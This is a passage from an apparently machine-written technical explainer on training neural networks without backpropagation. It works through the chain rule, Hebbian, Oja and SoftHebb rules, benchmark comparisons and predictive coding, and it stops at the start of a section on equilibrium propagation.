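# Training neural networks without backpropagation: local learning rules, their limits at scale, and what they offer for interpretability and control

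## What backpropagation does and what it means to do without it

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for training artificial neural networks. It carries an error signal backward from the output through every layer to calculate how much each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, contributed to the error. A training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Almost every large network in use, including the language models behind chatbots, got its weights this way. O'Reilly (2026) writes in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that no other learning method comes close.

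Researchers have nonetheless spent decades on ways of training networks without the backward pass. Some want a biologically plausible theory of learning. Others build chips or optical and mechanical devices on which a backward pass is difficult or impossible. Some also hope to improve AI safety, because if each part of a network learned from a nearby signal, people might find it easier to see what that part had learned and to steer it. How far a method serves these goals depends on what it drops when it drops backpropagation, and methods labeled "backpropagation-free" differ widely in this respect.

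### Two weights and the chain rule

A layered network is a chain of simple calculations. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The result is the unit's activity. The next layer does the same to the activities of the first, and so on up to the output. The layers in between are called "hidden" because the training data specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not what these units should do.

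A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output was. Training means finding weights that make the loss small across many examples, usually by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If it is negative, raising the weight a little lowers the loss. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient, then computes the gradients again.

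The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two weights and no activation function. The input is x = 2. A hidden unit multiplies it by w1 = 0.5, which gives h = 1. An output unit multiplies that by w2 = 0.8, which gives y = 0.8. The target is 1, so the loss, half the squared error ½(y − 1)², is 0.02.

The chain rule of calculus shows how each weight should change. When one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates of the steps.

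- The loss changes with the output at a rate of y − 1 = −0.2.
- The output changes with w2 at a rate of h = 1, so the gradient for w2 is −0.2 × 1 = −0.2.
- The output changes with h at a rate of w2 = 0.8, so the error signal at the hidden unit is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16.
- The hidden value changes with w1 at a rate of x = 2, so the gradient for w1 is −0.16 × 2 = −0.32.

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should go up. With a step size (learning rate) of 0.1, w1 becomes 0.532 and w2 becomes 0.82. The output rises to about 0.872, and the loss falls from 0.02 to about 0.008.

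Backpropagation is efficient because it reuses error signals, as it did when it used the −0.2 at the output to compute the gradients for both w2 and w1. In a real network, δ is the list of error signals at one layer and W is the matrix of weights leading up to it. The error signals for the layer below are Wᵀδ, multiplied unit by unit by the slope of the activation function, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Each weight's gradient is then the activity at its lower end times the error signal at its upper end. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every weight, however many there are.

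Another way to find the gradient is to change each weight slightly and measure how the loss changes. Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the loss by about 0.00032, which gives the same gradient of −0.32. But this takes an extra run per weight, so a network with a billion weights would need a billion extra runs for a single training step. *A Theory of Local Learning* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2015) formalised the comparison by scoring learning algorithms on the number of bits of information about the gradient that reach each weight, divided by the number of operations per weight. Backpropagation did better than the other algorithms it analysed on both measures.

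### From Hebb to Crick

The idea that a connection learns from the activity at its two ends is older than artificial neural networks with hidden layers. In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Baldi and Sadowski point out that Hebb's book contains no equations, which left later researchers to argue over which rules count as Hebbian. The first trainable artificial networks, in the late 1950s, had only one layer of adjustable weights. In those networks, the error at each output unit can be measured directly and is easy to correct. A hidden unit has no target of its own, so training it requires working out what it should have done, which is called the credit assignment problem.

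*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the chain-rule solution famous. The paper credits David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independent versions, and Paul Werbos had published on the idea in 1974. It drew attention mainly because the method produced hidden units that people could interpret. One network with two hidden units learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Another learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as that Colin has an aunt called Jennifer. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. One hidden unit had learned to separate English from Italian people, another tracked generation,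 and another tracked the branch of the family.

The same paper ends by conceding that the procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains". Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after co-discovering the structure of DNA, pressed the point in a much-cited commentary, *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). He complained that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects" and wrote that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation", a line still quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*.

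### Three objections, and why engineers share them

The error signal that reached the hidden unit, −0.16, is the output error, −0.2, times the weight w2, 0.8. The backward path has to use the same weight as the forward path, a requirement called weight transport. A computer reads w2 from memory a second time. A chemical synapse carries signals one way, so a brain would need a second synapse of matching strength to carry the error back, and whenever learning changed one synapse, something would have to change the other. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) attributes this biological objection to a 1987 paper by Stephen Grossberg.

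Backpropagation also makes layers wait to update their weights. The weight w1 cannot change until the network has computed y, compared it with the target and sent the error back down. Meanwhile, the computer must keep x = 2 and h = 1 in memory, because both appear in the gradients. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, distinguished three such delays. Under forward locking, a layer cannot compute its activity until the layers below have computed theirs. Under update locking, it cannot change its weights until the layers above have run forward. Under backwards locking, it must wait for them to run backward too. Later writers, including Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2024) in *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning*, often merge the last two and use "update locking" to mean that a layer must keep its activations in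 memory and wait for the backward pass. The finer distinction still matters for methods that send the output error directly to every layer, because they remove backwards locking but every layer still has to wait for the output.

In an experiment cited in *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), splitting a network into three separately trained blocks cut GPU memory use by a factor of 2.8.

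The remaining objection is that nobody has found the machinery for backpropagation in a brain. Backpropagation alternates between computing activities and computing derivatives, which take different arithmetic, and it needs a teacher at the output that can calculate the error. O'Reilly argues that this doesn't rule it out, because the cortex could approximate the gradient without sending a separate error signal. In his account, the cortex first settles into a prediction, then the actual outcome arrives, and the difference between the two states of activity, about a tenth of a second apart, approximates the gradient. The main experimental support comes from Jang and colleagues (2026), who stimulated pairs of connected neurons *in vitro* for 200 milliseconds at a time. The connection strengthened when the firing rate rose from 25 to 50 hertz halfway through, and weakened when it fell from 50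 to 25. Steady rates left it unchanged, even 50 hertz, which involved the most activity and would have strengthened the connection under a simple Hebbian rule. This is good evidence that a synapse can respond to a change over time, as the theory requires, but it doesn't show that the changes reaching neurons deep in the cortex carry the right error.

Chip designers care about this because analogue devices share some of the limits of nerve cells. Momeni and colleagues review physical neural networks, in which light, sound or electric current does the arithmetic directly. The forward pass happens when a signal goes through the device. The backward pass needs the transposed weights and the slope of every activation function, which engineers may not know exactly for optical hardware. They therefore often train a simulation of the device on an ordinary computer and copy the weights over, but the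 simulation misses noise, misalignments and manufacturing flaws. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (Guo, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that most physical networks still depend on digital computers for training.

The other attraction of training without backpropagation is that it might use less energy. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, attribute the high energy use of training to repeated forward and backward passes and to synchronised updates to huge numbers of weights. Momeni and colleagues suggest that physical systems that perform gradient descent themselves might use as little as a ten-thousandth of the energy that graphics processors need, but they describe physical networks as small laboratory demonstrations. On mainstream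 accelerators, local learning can use more energy than backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, observe that these chips are suited to backpropagation's dense, batched matrix arithmetic and handle sparse, asynchronous local updates badly.

### What a method can leave out

Training a network without backpropagation can mean three very different things: dropping the layer-by-layer backward pass, using no loss gradient at all, or no longer improving the weights in small steps.

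The mildest departure from backpropagation gives up only the backward pass. One way to do this is to estimate the gradient of the final loss by other means, such as randomly perturbing the weights or using a separate set of feedback connections. Another is to give each layer its own loss. Suppose the hidden unit in the example has an auxiliary output head with weight 0.6 and the same target of 1. The head predicts 0.6, an error of −0.4, and the chain rule gives w1 a gradient of −0.4 × 0.6 × 2 = −0.48. This calculation doesn't use w2 or y. It is still gradient descent, but the chain rule is applied over fewer steps.

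In this case the local gradient has the same sign as the end-to-end one (−0.32), but this isn't guaranteed. With a head weight of −0.6, the local gradient for w1 would be +1.92, and the update would lower w1 even though, with w2 unchanged, raising it would reduce the error in the final output.

Some methods make a more drastic change and don't use the gradient of any loss. A plain Hebbian rule would raise w2 in proportion to h × y = 0.8, and would make the same change if the target were 0. Evolutionary search uses a score only to choose which of many candidate networks survive, so it doesn't need to calculate a gradient.

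Training can also do without small steps. If h stays at 1, a single division gives the best value for w2, which is 1. With many units and many examples, the division becomes a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve in one large matrix calculation. The solution is exact only for a layer whose inputs don't change.

Most methods called backpropagation-free still follow a gradient. The Forward-Forward algorithm and block-wise training follow the gradient of a layer's or block's own loss. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation follow the gradient of an energy function, a number that the network's activity settles to minimise, and in specified limits their updates match those of backpropagation. FFzero, which Guo and colleagues built to avoid both backpropagation and automatic differentiation, estimates slopes from forward runs and descends them layer by layer. When a paper claims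 to train without backpropagation, it is therefore useful to ask which loss the method descends and how far information about that loss has to travel.

### How local is local?

A local learning rule changes a weight using only information available at or near it. Baldi and Sadowski pointed out that this definition doesn't determine which rules are local until someone lists which quantities count as available. Backpropagation's update is the sending unit's activity times the error signal at the receiving unit. If that error signal counts as local, then backpropagation is a local rule, so the definition also has to consider how the signal reached the unit.

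Locality comes in degrees. The strictest rules use only the weight and the activity of the two units it connects. Looser ones add a signal sent to the whole network, such as a reward. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, uses the term more broadly, for anything computed from information within a single layer. Block-wise training is looser still, because it uses ordinary backpropagation within each group of consecutive layers. A supervised rule, which uses the correct answer, can still be fully local if that answer is available where the weight is updated.

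Baldi and Sadowski showed that stacking strictly local rules can yield interesting hidden representations but cannot learn complex input–output functions, even when the top layer has its targets. To learn such functions, the deep layers also need information about the targets, which must reach them through what Baldi and Sadowski call a learning channel. The table groups the main families of methods by how they handle this requirement.

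| Family | Backward pass through all layers? | What the update follows | Small steps? | What a weight change draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end backpropagation | Yes | Exact gradient of the final loss | Yes | The whole network |
| Hebbian and competitive rules | No | Usually no stated loss | Yes | The two connected units, sometimes their rivals in the layer |
| Predictive coding, equilibrium propagation | No; activity settles instead | Gradient of an energy function | Yes | Neighbouring units, after settling |
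| Feedback alignment | Replaced by separate feedback weights | Approximate gradient of the final loss | Yes | Own activity plus the error sent back |
| Target propagation | Replaced by targets sent downward | Each layer's distance from its target | Yes | One layer and its target |
| Forward-Forward | No | Gradient of a layer's own score | Yes | One layer |
| Block-wise training | Only inside each block | Gradient of the block's own loss | Yes | One block and its auxiliary head |
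| Closed-form solutions | No | Exact minimum of a least-squares loss | No | A layer's inputs and targets |
| Search by perturbation | No | Gradient estimated from changes in the loss | Yes | Own nudge plus one number for the whole network |
| Evolutionary search | No | Ranking of candidate networks | Yes, by selection | One score per candidate |

Some variants don't fit their rows exactly, and other surveys classify the field differently. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) sorts methods into six families by the source of the signals that drive learning. Al Mubasher and Awad catalogued 32 pairings of a network type with a learning rule, chosen to represent the field, and found that half rely on exact gradients of a global loss. That count describes only their sample. Their more informative finding is that the largest demonstrations cluster among methods that use such gradients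 or something close to them.

### The yardsticks

Accuracy claims in this field mostly rest on five collections of labelled images. Accuracy is the share of unseen images that the network classifies correctly.

| Benchmark | Training images | Classes | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, grey | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 small colour photographs, 32 × 32 | 10 | 10% |
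| CIFAR-100 | 50,000, same format | 100 | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 colour photographs, 64 × 64 | 200 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | About 1.28 million photographs, commonly cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Papers often report two accuracy figures when a dataset has many classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is the right class, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its first five guesses. A standard 50-layer residual network, trained end to end, reaches about 76% top-1 and 93% top-5 on ImageNet.

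The usual measure for language models is perplexity, the model's average uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better, but perplexities are comparable only if the models were tested on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

Many of the methods in the table were first tested on MNIST, where even simple models score well. A linear classifier, which has no hidden layer and computes ten weighted sums of the 784 pixels, gets about 92%. A network with one hidden layer of several thousand units gets roughly 97 or 98% even if its incoming weights stay random and only its output weights are trained, a design that Momeni and colleagues call an extreme learning machine. An ordinary fully connected network trained end to end gets about 98.5%. If a new learning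 rule reaches 97% on MNIST, its hidden layers may therefore have learned nothing. It is harder to score well on CIFAR-10 by accident. A linear classifier on the raw pixels gets only about 40%, while a good residual network trained end to end gets about 95%.

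## Hebbian and competitive learning

Hebb's 1949 proposal is easy to turn into arithmetic. Let x be the activity at the lower end of a connection, y the activity at the upper end and η the learning rate. Hebb's rule changes the weight by

Δw = η · y · x

The Hebbian rule is about as local as a learning rule can be, but it doesn't work on its own because the weights grow without limit.

Under Hebb's rule, a larger weight produces a larger output, which produces a larger weight change. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the hidden activity was 1 and w2 was 0.8, so the output was 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, Hebb's rule adds 0.08 to w2. The output rises to 0.88, so the next step adds 0.088. The output passes the target of 1 after three steps and reaches about 94 after fifty.

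The weights of a neuron with several inputs also grow without limit, but as they grow they turn toward the direction in which the inputs vary most, called the first principal component. Let x be the list of inputs and w the list of weights, so that y = w·x. If the inputs average zero, Hebb's rule changes the weights on average by ηCw, where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Suppose C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], so that two inputs each have a variance of 2 and tend to rise and fall together. Multiplying C by a vector along (1, 1) triples the vector, while a vector along (1, −1) is unchanged. With η = 0.1, each step on average multiplies the part of w along (1, 1) by 1.3 and the part along (1, −1) by 1.1. The first part grows faster, so w turns toward (1, 1), the first principal component of these inputs.

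### Oja's rule

The Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja kept the direction and fixed the length. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, started from a Hebbian neuron whose weight vector must keep a length of 1. The obvious way to enforce this is to divide by the length after every update, but then each weight's change depends on all the neuron's other weights. For small learning rates there is a shortcut:

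1. After a Hebbian step the weights are w + ηyx. Because w·x = y and w had length 1, the new squared length is 1 + 2ηy², plus a term in η² that is small enough to ignore.
2. Dividing by the new length is then almost the same as multiplying by 1 − ηy².
3. Multiplying out and again dropping the η² terms gives w + ηyx − ηy²w.

The change in the weights is therefore

Δw = η · y · (x − y · w)

This is Hebb's rule with a decay term that grows with the square of the output. Updating each weight requires only its input, its current value and the neuron's output.

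For the example above, the average change under Oja's rule is η(Cw − (wᵀCw)w), where wᵀCw is the variance of the neuron's output. Start from w = (1, 0). Then Cw = (2, 1) and wᵀCw = 2, so the bracket is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). This change turns the weights toward the leading eigenvector of C, (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). The plain Hebbian rule would have moved w along (2, 1), mostly making it longer. With η = 0.1, Oja's rule changes the weights to (1, 0.1), and the next step changes them by about (−0.012, 0.098), so the first weight has begun to shrink.

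The weights stop changing when Cw equals (wᵀCw)w, which requires w to be an eigenvector of C with length 1. The direction (1, −1)/√2 also meets this condition, but it is unstable because any slight tilt toward (1, 1) grows by about 20% per step. In practice the neuron ends at (1, 1)/√2 or its mirror image, and its output captures 3 of the 4 units of variance in the data. If the inputs don't average zero, the learned direction partly reflects their mean.

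### Getting neurons to learn different things

If ten neurons receive the same inputs and each is trained with Oja's rule, all ten learn the same direction, up to sign. A useful layer therefore needs some way to make its neurons learn different directions.

One way to keep neurons from learning the same feature is anti-Hebbian learning, which weakens connections when the neurons at both ends are active. Between neurons of the same layer, such connections become inhibitory, and neurons that used to fire together stop doing so. Terence Sanger's 1989 extension of Oja's rule instead trains each neuron on what the earlier ones have left unexplained, which recovers the principal components one after another. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, left Sanger's rule out of their model because each update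 needs the weights of other neurons.

The most common remedy is competition. Under hard winner-take-all, only the neuron that responds most strongly to an input changes its weights. A typical update is η·y·(x − w), which moves the winner's weights slightly toward the input. Over many images, each neuron's weights move toward the average of the images it wins, much as in k-means clustering.

Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, added a penalty for runner-up neurons. Their rule reduces to Oja's in a special case. In the fast version they ran, the weights of the neuron that responds most strongly to an image move toward that image, and a runner-up's weights move away from it at 0.4 times the strength on MNIST and 0.3 times on CIFAR-10. This discourages near-duplicate neurons and gives them negative weights, which mark where a digit has no ink.

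Their network had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, which learned without labels. They then froze that layer and trained only the ten output units on labels, by gradient descent. On MNIST the test error was 1.52%, against about 1.5% for the same network trained end to end. On CIFAR-10 neither network did well, with an error of 49.25% against 44.74%. The paper became known for the MNIST result, but the CIFAR-10 gap is more informative because random hidden weights do nearly as well on MNIST.

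### SoftHebb

Hard competition throws away information about how close the contest was. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, used a graded version. Let u_k be neuron k's weighted sum of its inputs. The softmax function turns the sums of all the neurons in a layer into positive shares that add up to 1:

y_k = exp(u_k / τ) / Σ_l exp(u_l / τ)

The temperature τ sets how much of the total goes to the leader. At τ = 1, three neurons with sums of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weight from input i to neuron k then changes by

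Δw_ik = η · y_k · (x_i − u_k · w_ik)

This is Oja's rule, except that the leading factor is the neuron's share of the competition instead of its raw output. Journé and colleagues also reversed the sign of the update for every neuron except the strongest. In the example, the strongest neuron's weights move toward the image with strength 0.67, while the other two neurons' weights move away with strengths 0.24 and 0.09.

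*SoftHebb* (2021) gave the theory behind the rule by treating soft winner-take-all networks as a form of Bayesian inference. Each neuron stands for a possible hidden cause of the input, and its share of the layer's activity is the probability of that cause. Under certain assumptions, the rule also lowers the usual classification loss without using labels.

Journé and colleagues trained convolutional networks, in which each neuron applies one small set of weights to every patch of the image. They trained each layer with a single pass through the images, then froze it before training the next. They used labels only at the end, to train a linear classifier on the last layer's output, for 50 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet.

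| Dataset | Hidden layers | SoftHebb | Same network, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 99.35% | 99.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 80.31% | 83.97% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 27.3% | Not run |

These results were striking in 2022 for a rule that uses no feedback. Earlier Hebbian networks had gained little or nothing from extra layers, and some did worse than networks with random weights. On CIFAR-10 with a single convolutional layer, hard winner-take-all got 62.7%, random weights 63.9%, SoftHebb 71.1% and end-to-end backpropagation 72.4%. SoftHebb nearly matched backpropagation at one layer and improved with depth, though backpropagation improved more. Its ImageNet score is well above the 14.0% that the same architecture got with random weights, but far below what backpropagation achieves.

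The CIFAR-10 gap was also larger than it first seemed. Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on the same design in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*. SoftHebb again got about 80.4%, but their end-to-end version reached 87.0%.

### Unsupervised rules in 2025 and 2026

Later work has refined the competition without changing the CIFAR-10 score much. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón returned to hard winner-take-all in Journé and colleagues' three-layer network. They added inhibition between neighbouring neurons and a rule that strengthens a connection when the receiving neuron's activity is above a moving threshold and weakens it when the activity is below. Again, only the classifier used labels. The network reached 75.2% on CIFAR-10, 10.6 points above the previous best for hard competition at that depth. Their end-to-end run also reached 75.2%, but the tie mostly reflects an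 undertrained baseline, since that run lasted only 20 passes through the data and others have reached 84 to 87% with the same architecture.

Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, built a much more elaborate system, in which fixed filters modelled on early vision feed four competitive layers, an associative memory and a feedback loop. All the learnable connections follow local rules. The system reached 80.1% on CIFAR-10, 5.7 points behind an end-to-end network with the same number of parameters. The fixed filters and untrained layers alone got 61.4%, so learning added nearly 19 points. Labels train only the final classifier, but the researchers acknowledged that they had also used validation accuracy to choose settings such as the batch size and the mix of rules. Krotov and Hopfield tuned on labelled validation images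 too. In this literature, "unsupervised" usually means that the weights are learned without labels, although researchers use labels to choose the design.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Hebbian Principle*, took a different route, which they call structural projection. They started from the loss that Oja's rule implicitly minimises and simplified it to

L = ‖YYᵀ − XXᵀ‖²

Here each row of X is one image as it enters a layer, and the matching row of Y is the same image as it leaves. XXᵀ gives the similarity of each pair of images on the way in, and YYᵀ gives it on the way out. Minimising L makes the layer preserve these similarities. For a linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs, the best solution is provably a projection onto the leading principal components, so minimising L achieves the same result as Oja's rule, but for a whole layer at once.

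In the actual networks, a small side network first compresses a layer's output to 256 numbers, and the loss applies to those. A second loss pushes the compressed features to be uncorrelated. Gradients flow back through the side network into the layer, so the method uses a short stretch of backpropagation with an unsupervised target and isn't strictly Hebbian. Three convolutional layers learned this way, and only the output layer used labels. The network reached 81.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40.33% on Tiny ImageNet. SoftHebb in the same architecture got 78.86% and 34.12%, and end-to-end training got 88.7% and 45.3%.

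The Tiny ImageNet result is the main advance, since Hebbian methods have tended to perform poorly on that dataset. The comparison in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) lists an earlier Hebbian network at 37.0% top-5 accuracy, while an ordinary convolutional network gets 60.7%.

It is less clear that preserving similarities produced the advance. When Deng and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10, the similarity loss reached 65.4% alone and 78.9% with the side network. The decorrelation loss with the side network reached 80.7% without the similarity loss. All three together reached 81.2%, so the similarity loss added about half a point. Fatan Serj and colleagues found something similar in a very different system, where removing anti-Hebbian decorrelation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, more than removing any other component. Much of the benefit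 of these rules seems to come from keeping neurons from duplicating one another.

One advantage of unsupervised features is that they lose less accuracy when transferred to another dataset. When Deng and colleagues trained the convolutional layers on Tiny ImageNet and only the classifier on CIFAR-10, their method lost about 1 point compared with training everything on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation lost 7 points, from 88.7% to 81.7%, because its features had specialised in the original task. It was still more accurate than their method, by less than 2 points.

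### Why depth stops helping

The small covariance example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the two inputs belong to class A when the first is larger than the second, and to class B otherwise. The class then depends only on the difference between the inputs, which lies along (1, −1), the direction with the smaller variance. A neuron trained with Oja's rule outputs the sum instead. The rule works as intended, but the neuron discards the difference, and no later layer can recover it from the neuron's output.

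Adding a second neuron to the layer would preserve the difference. But the next layer, trained the same way, would then receive two uncorrelated inputs with variances of 3 and 1, and its first neuron would pick out the one with a variance of 3, so the second layer would learn nothing new. Competition and nonlinear activation functions help real networks do better than this, as SoftHebb's gain from one layer to three shows. Still, each layer summarises what is common in its input, which doesn't necessarily help distinguish cats from dogs. End-to-end training can favour a feature in layer 2 that is useless by itself but that layer 5 can use. Unsupervised training of each layer doesn't favour such features, which is how Baldi and Sadowski's result that deep layers need information about the targets shows up in practice.

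One defence is to discard as little information as possible. In SoftHebb, depth helped only when each layer had several times as many neurons as the one before, and Journé and colleagues settled on four times. Their ImageNet network starts with 48 neurons per image position and at that rate would have 12,288 by the fifth layer. On CIFAR-10 the last hidden layer passes 24,576 numbers to the classifier, which uses labels to pick out the useful ones. Some of the apparent benefit of depth therefore comes from giving the supervised classifier more to choose from. With two fully connected layers and no such widening, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Journé and colleagues' network fell from 43.9% to 32.9%.

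Errors also build up because each layer is frozen before the next one starts training, so nothing later can correct it. Deng and colleagues saw their gains shrink as they added convolutional layers, which they attributed to noise that local learning has no signal to remove. Deep Hebbian networks can also be unstable. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026), a network without normalisation (rescaling of the activities between layers) gave no stable results with more than one hidden layer. Related Hebbian networks have run reliably with ten hidden layers, but the same work found that a ten-layer version with an added pressure to compress its representations gradually lost information the task required.

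### Adding a task signal

If the features lack information about the task, supplying some should help. Fatan Serj and colleagues tested this with a control that let the classifier's gradient flow back into the features. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100.

Labels can also reach the hidden layers without any gradient. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) assigns every hidden neuron to one of the ten classes in advance. An image passes through the network once, and each class gets a score from the squared activities of its neurons in all the layers. If the correct class wins by a wide enough margin, no weights change. Otherwise, neurons of the correct class make a Hebbian update, neurons of the highest-scoring wrong class make the opposite update, and the rest don't change. The method needs no backward pass or separate classifier, but every layer uses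 labels.

With a network of 55.7 million weights, this gave 98.1% on MNIST and 80.7% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the best unsupervised rules. The label signal is very coarse. At any moment it is a plus for one group of neurons and a minus for another, and it is the same in every layer. A neuron in the first layer gets no indication of whether later layers are making good use of its output.

Hua and colleagues supplied a far more detailed signal. Their method begins with an update almost identical to SoftHebb's, Δw = u·(x − y·w), where u is now the neuron's softmax share and y its weighted sum. They keep only the size of this number and discard its sign. To get the sign, they run ordinary end-to-end backpropagation with the labels. The sign of each weight's loss gradient decides whether that weight goes up or down. (The published algorithm adds the signed step to the weight, which would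 increase the loss; a minus sign is presumably missing.)

They say the sign stands in for neuromodulators such as dopamine, which can reverse the direction of change at a synapse. The analogy is loose because a neuromodulator spreads through tissue and affects many synapses alike, whereas this method needs a separate, correct sign for each weight. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, that means about 11.7 million signs per training step. Computing them takes labels, a full backward pass, transposed weights and stored activities, so the method keeps every feature of backpropagation that Hebbian learning was supposed to remove.

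Their ImageNet results, as top-1 accuracy, were much better than any earlier Hebbian method's:

| Network | SoftHebb | Hebbian size, gradient sign | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb's small convolutional design | 26.08% | 53.71% | 58.84% |
| VGG-16 | – | 65.58% | 71.50% |
| ResNet-18 | – | 65.78% | 69.57% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 73.14% | 75.99% |

If g is the gradient for a weight and h is its Hebbian update, the weight changes by −η·sign(g)·|h|, so backpropagation sets the direction of the change and the Hebbian term sets its size. For a small step, the loss changes by −η times the sum of |g|·|h| over all the weights. The loss therefore falls whatever the Hebbian term contains, unless that term is zero everywhere the gradient is nonzero.

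The step sizes do seem to matter. When Hua and colleagues used the sign alone and moved every weight by the same amount, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.4% to 81.0% in the SoftHebb design and from 86.7% to 63.2% in a 20-layer residual network. But they trained the sign-only version without momentum or the other aids that sign-based training normally relies on. They also report no test with varied step sizes unrelated to the neurons' activity, so the results don't show whether the Hebbian formula offers any benefit beyond varying the step sizes.

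The first row is the most informative for purely unsupervised rules. On the same small design, SoftHebb trailed backpropagation by 32.8 points and the signed version trailed by 5.1. The methods also differ in that the signed version trains all the layers together, whereas SoftHebb trains and freezes them in turn. Even so, tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A Hebbian rule can apparently set the size of a weight change reasonably well from local activity, but on ImageNet it does badly at setting the direction.

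## Energy-based training: predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Energy-based training tries to give each weight the direction of change that Hebbian rules lack, while keeping the update local. Connections carry influence both ways, so when training pulls the output toward the target, the activities in every layer below shift too. Each weight then changes according to these shifted activities.

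An energy function assigns one number to the whole set of activities in a network, given its weights and input. The activities change until this energy cannot fall any further, much as beads joined by springs move until the total energy stored in the springs cannot fall any further. If the energy is a sum of terms that each involve two neighbouring layers, the direction in which a unit's activity must change to lower it depends only on that unit's neighbours. Once the activities stop changing, the network is at equilibrium, and training changes each weight slightly to lower the energy further.

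### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain. In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it. As Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, recount, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz applied the same mathematics to classifiers in 2017 by running the predictions from input to output, as in an ordinary network. The energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors:

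E = ½ Σ_k ‖h_k − f_k(h_{k−1})‖²

Here h_k is the list of activities in layer k, h_0 is the input, and f_k is the layer's usual calculation (multiply by the weights, add up, apply the activation function). f_k(h_{k−1}) is the prediction for layer k from the layer below. In an ordinary forward pass, every layer's activities equal their prediction, so the energy is zero.

Training on one example starts with a forward pass. The program then clamps the output activities, fixing them at the target values. In the settling phase, usually called inference, the hidden activities change to lower the energy while the weights stay fixed. The learning phase then updates the weights with the activities held fixed.

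The two-weight network from the first section shows both phases. Its input is 2, its weights are w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.8, and its forward pass gives h = 1 and y = 0.8 against a target of 1. With the output clamped to 1, the energy is

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(1 − 0.8h)²

At h = 1 the first term is zero and the second is 0.02, which is the ordinary loss. The slope of the energy with respect to h is (h − 1) − 0.8(1 − 0.8h), or 1.64h − 1.8. At h = 1 this is −0.16, the same error signal that backpropagation computed for the hidden unit. With a step size of 0.5, h moves to 1.08, then 1.094, then 1.097, and settles at 1.8/1.64, about 1.098.

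The error has now spread over both layers. The hidden unit is 0.098 above its prediction, and the output is 0.122 above its own. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its upper end times the activity at its lower end. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the changes are 0.098 × 2 = 0.195 for w1 and 0.122 × 1.098 = 0.134 for w2, compared with 0.32 and 0.20 under backpropagation. The predictive coding update points in almost the same direction, about 2 degrees off, but is 37% shorter.

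The weight update is as local as Hebb's rule, with a prediction error in place of the raw output. But during settling, the pull on h from above was 0.8 times the output error, so the downward path used w2 again. Seely and Gould acknowledge that this weight transport remains a problem for predictive coding. Layers also still have to wait to update, because the weights change only after the activities have settled.

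### Equilibrium propagation

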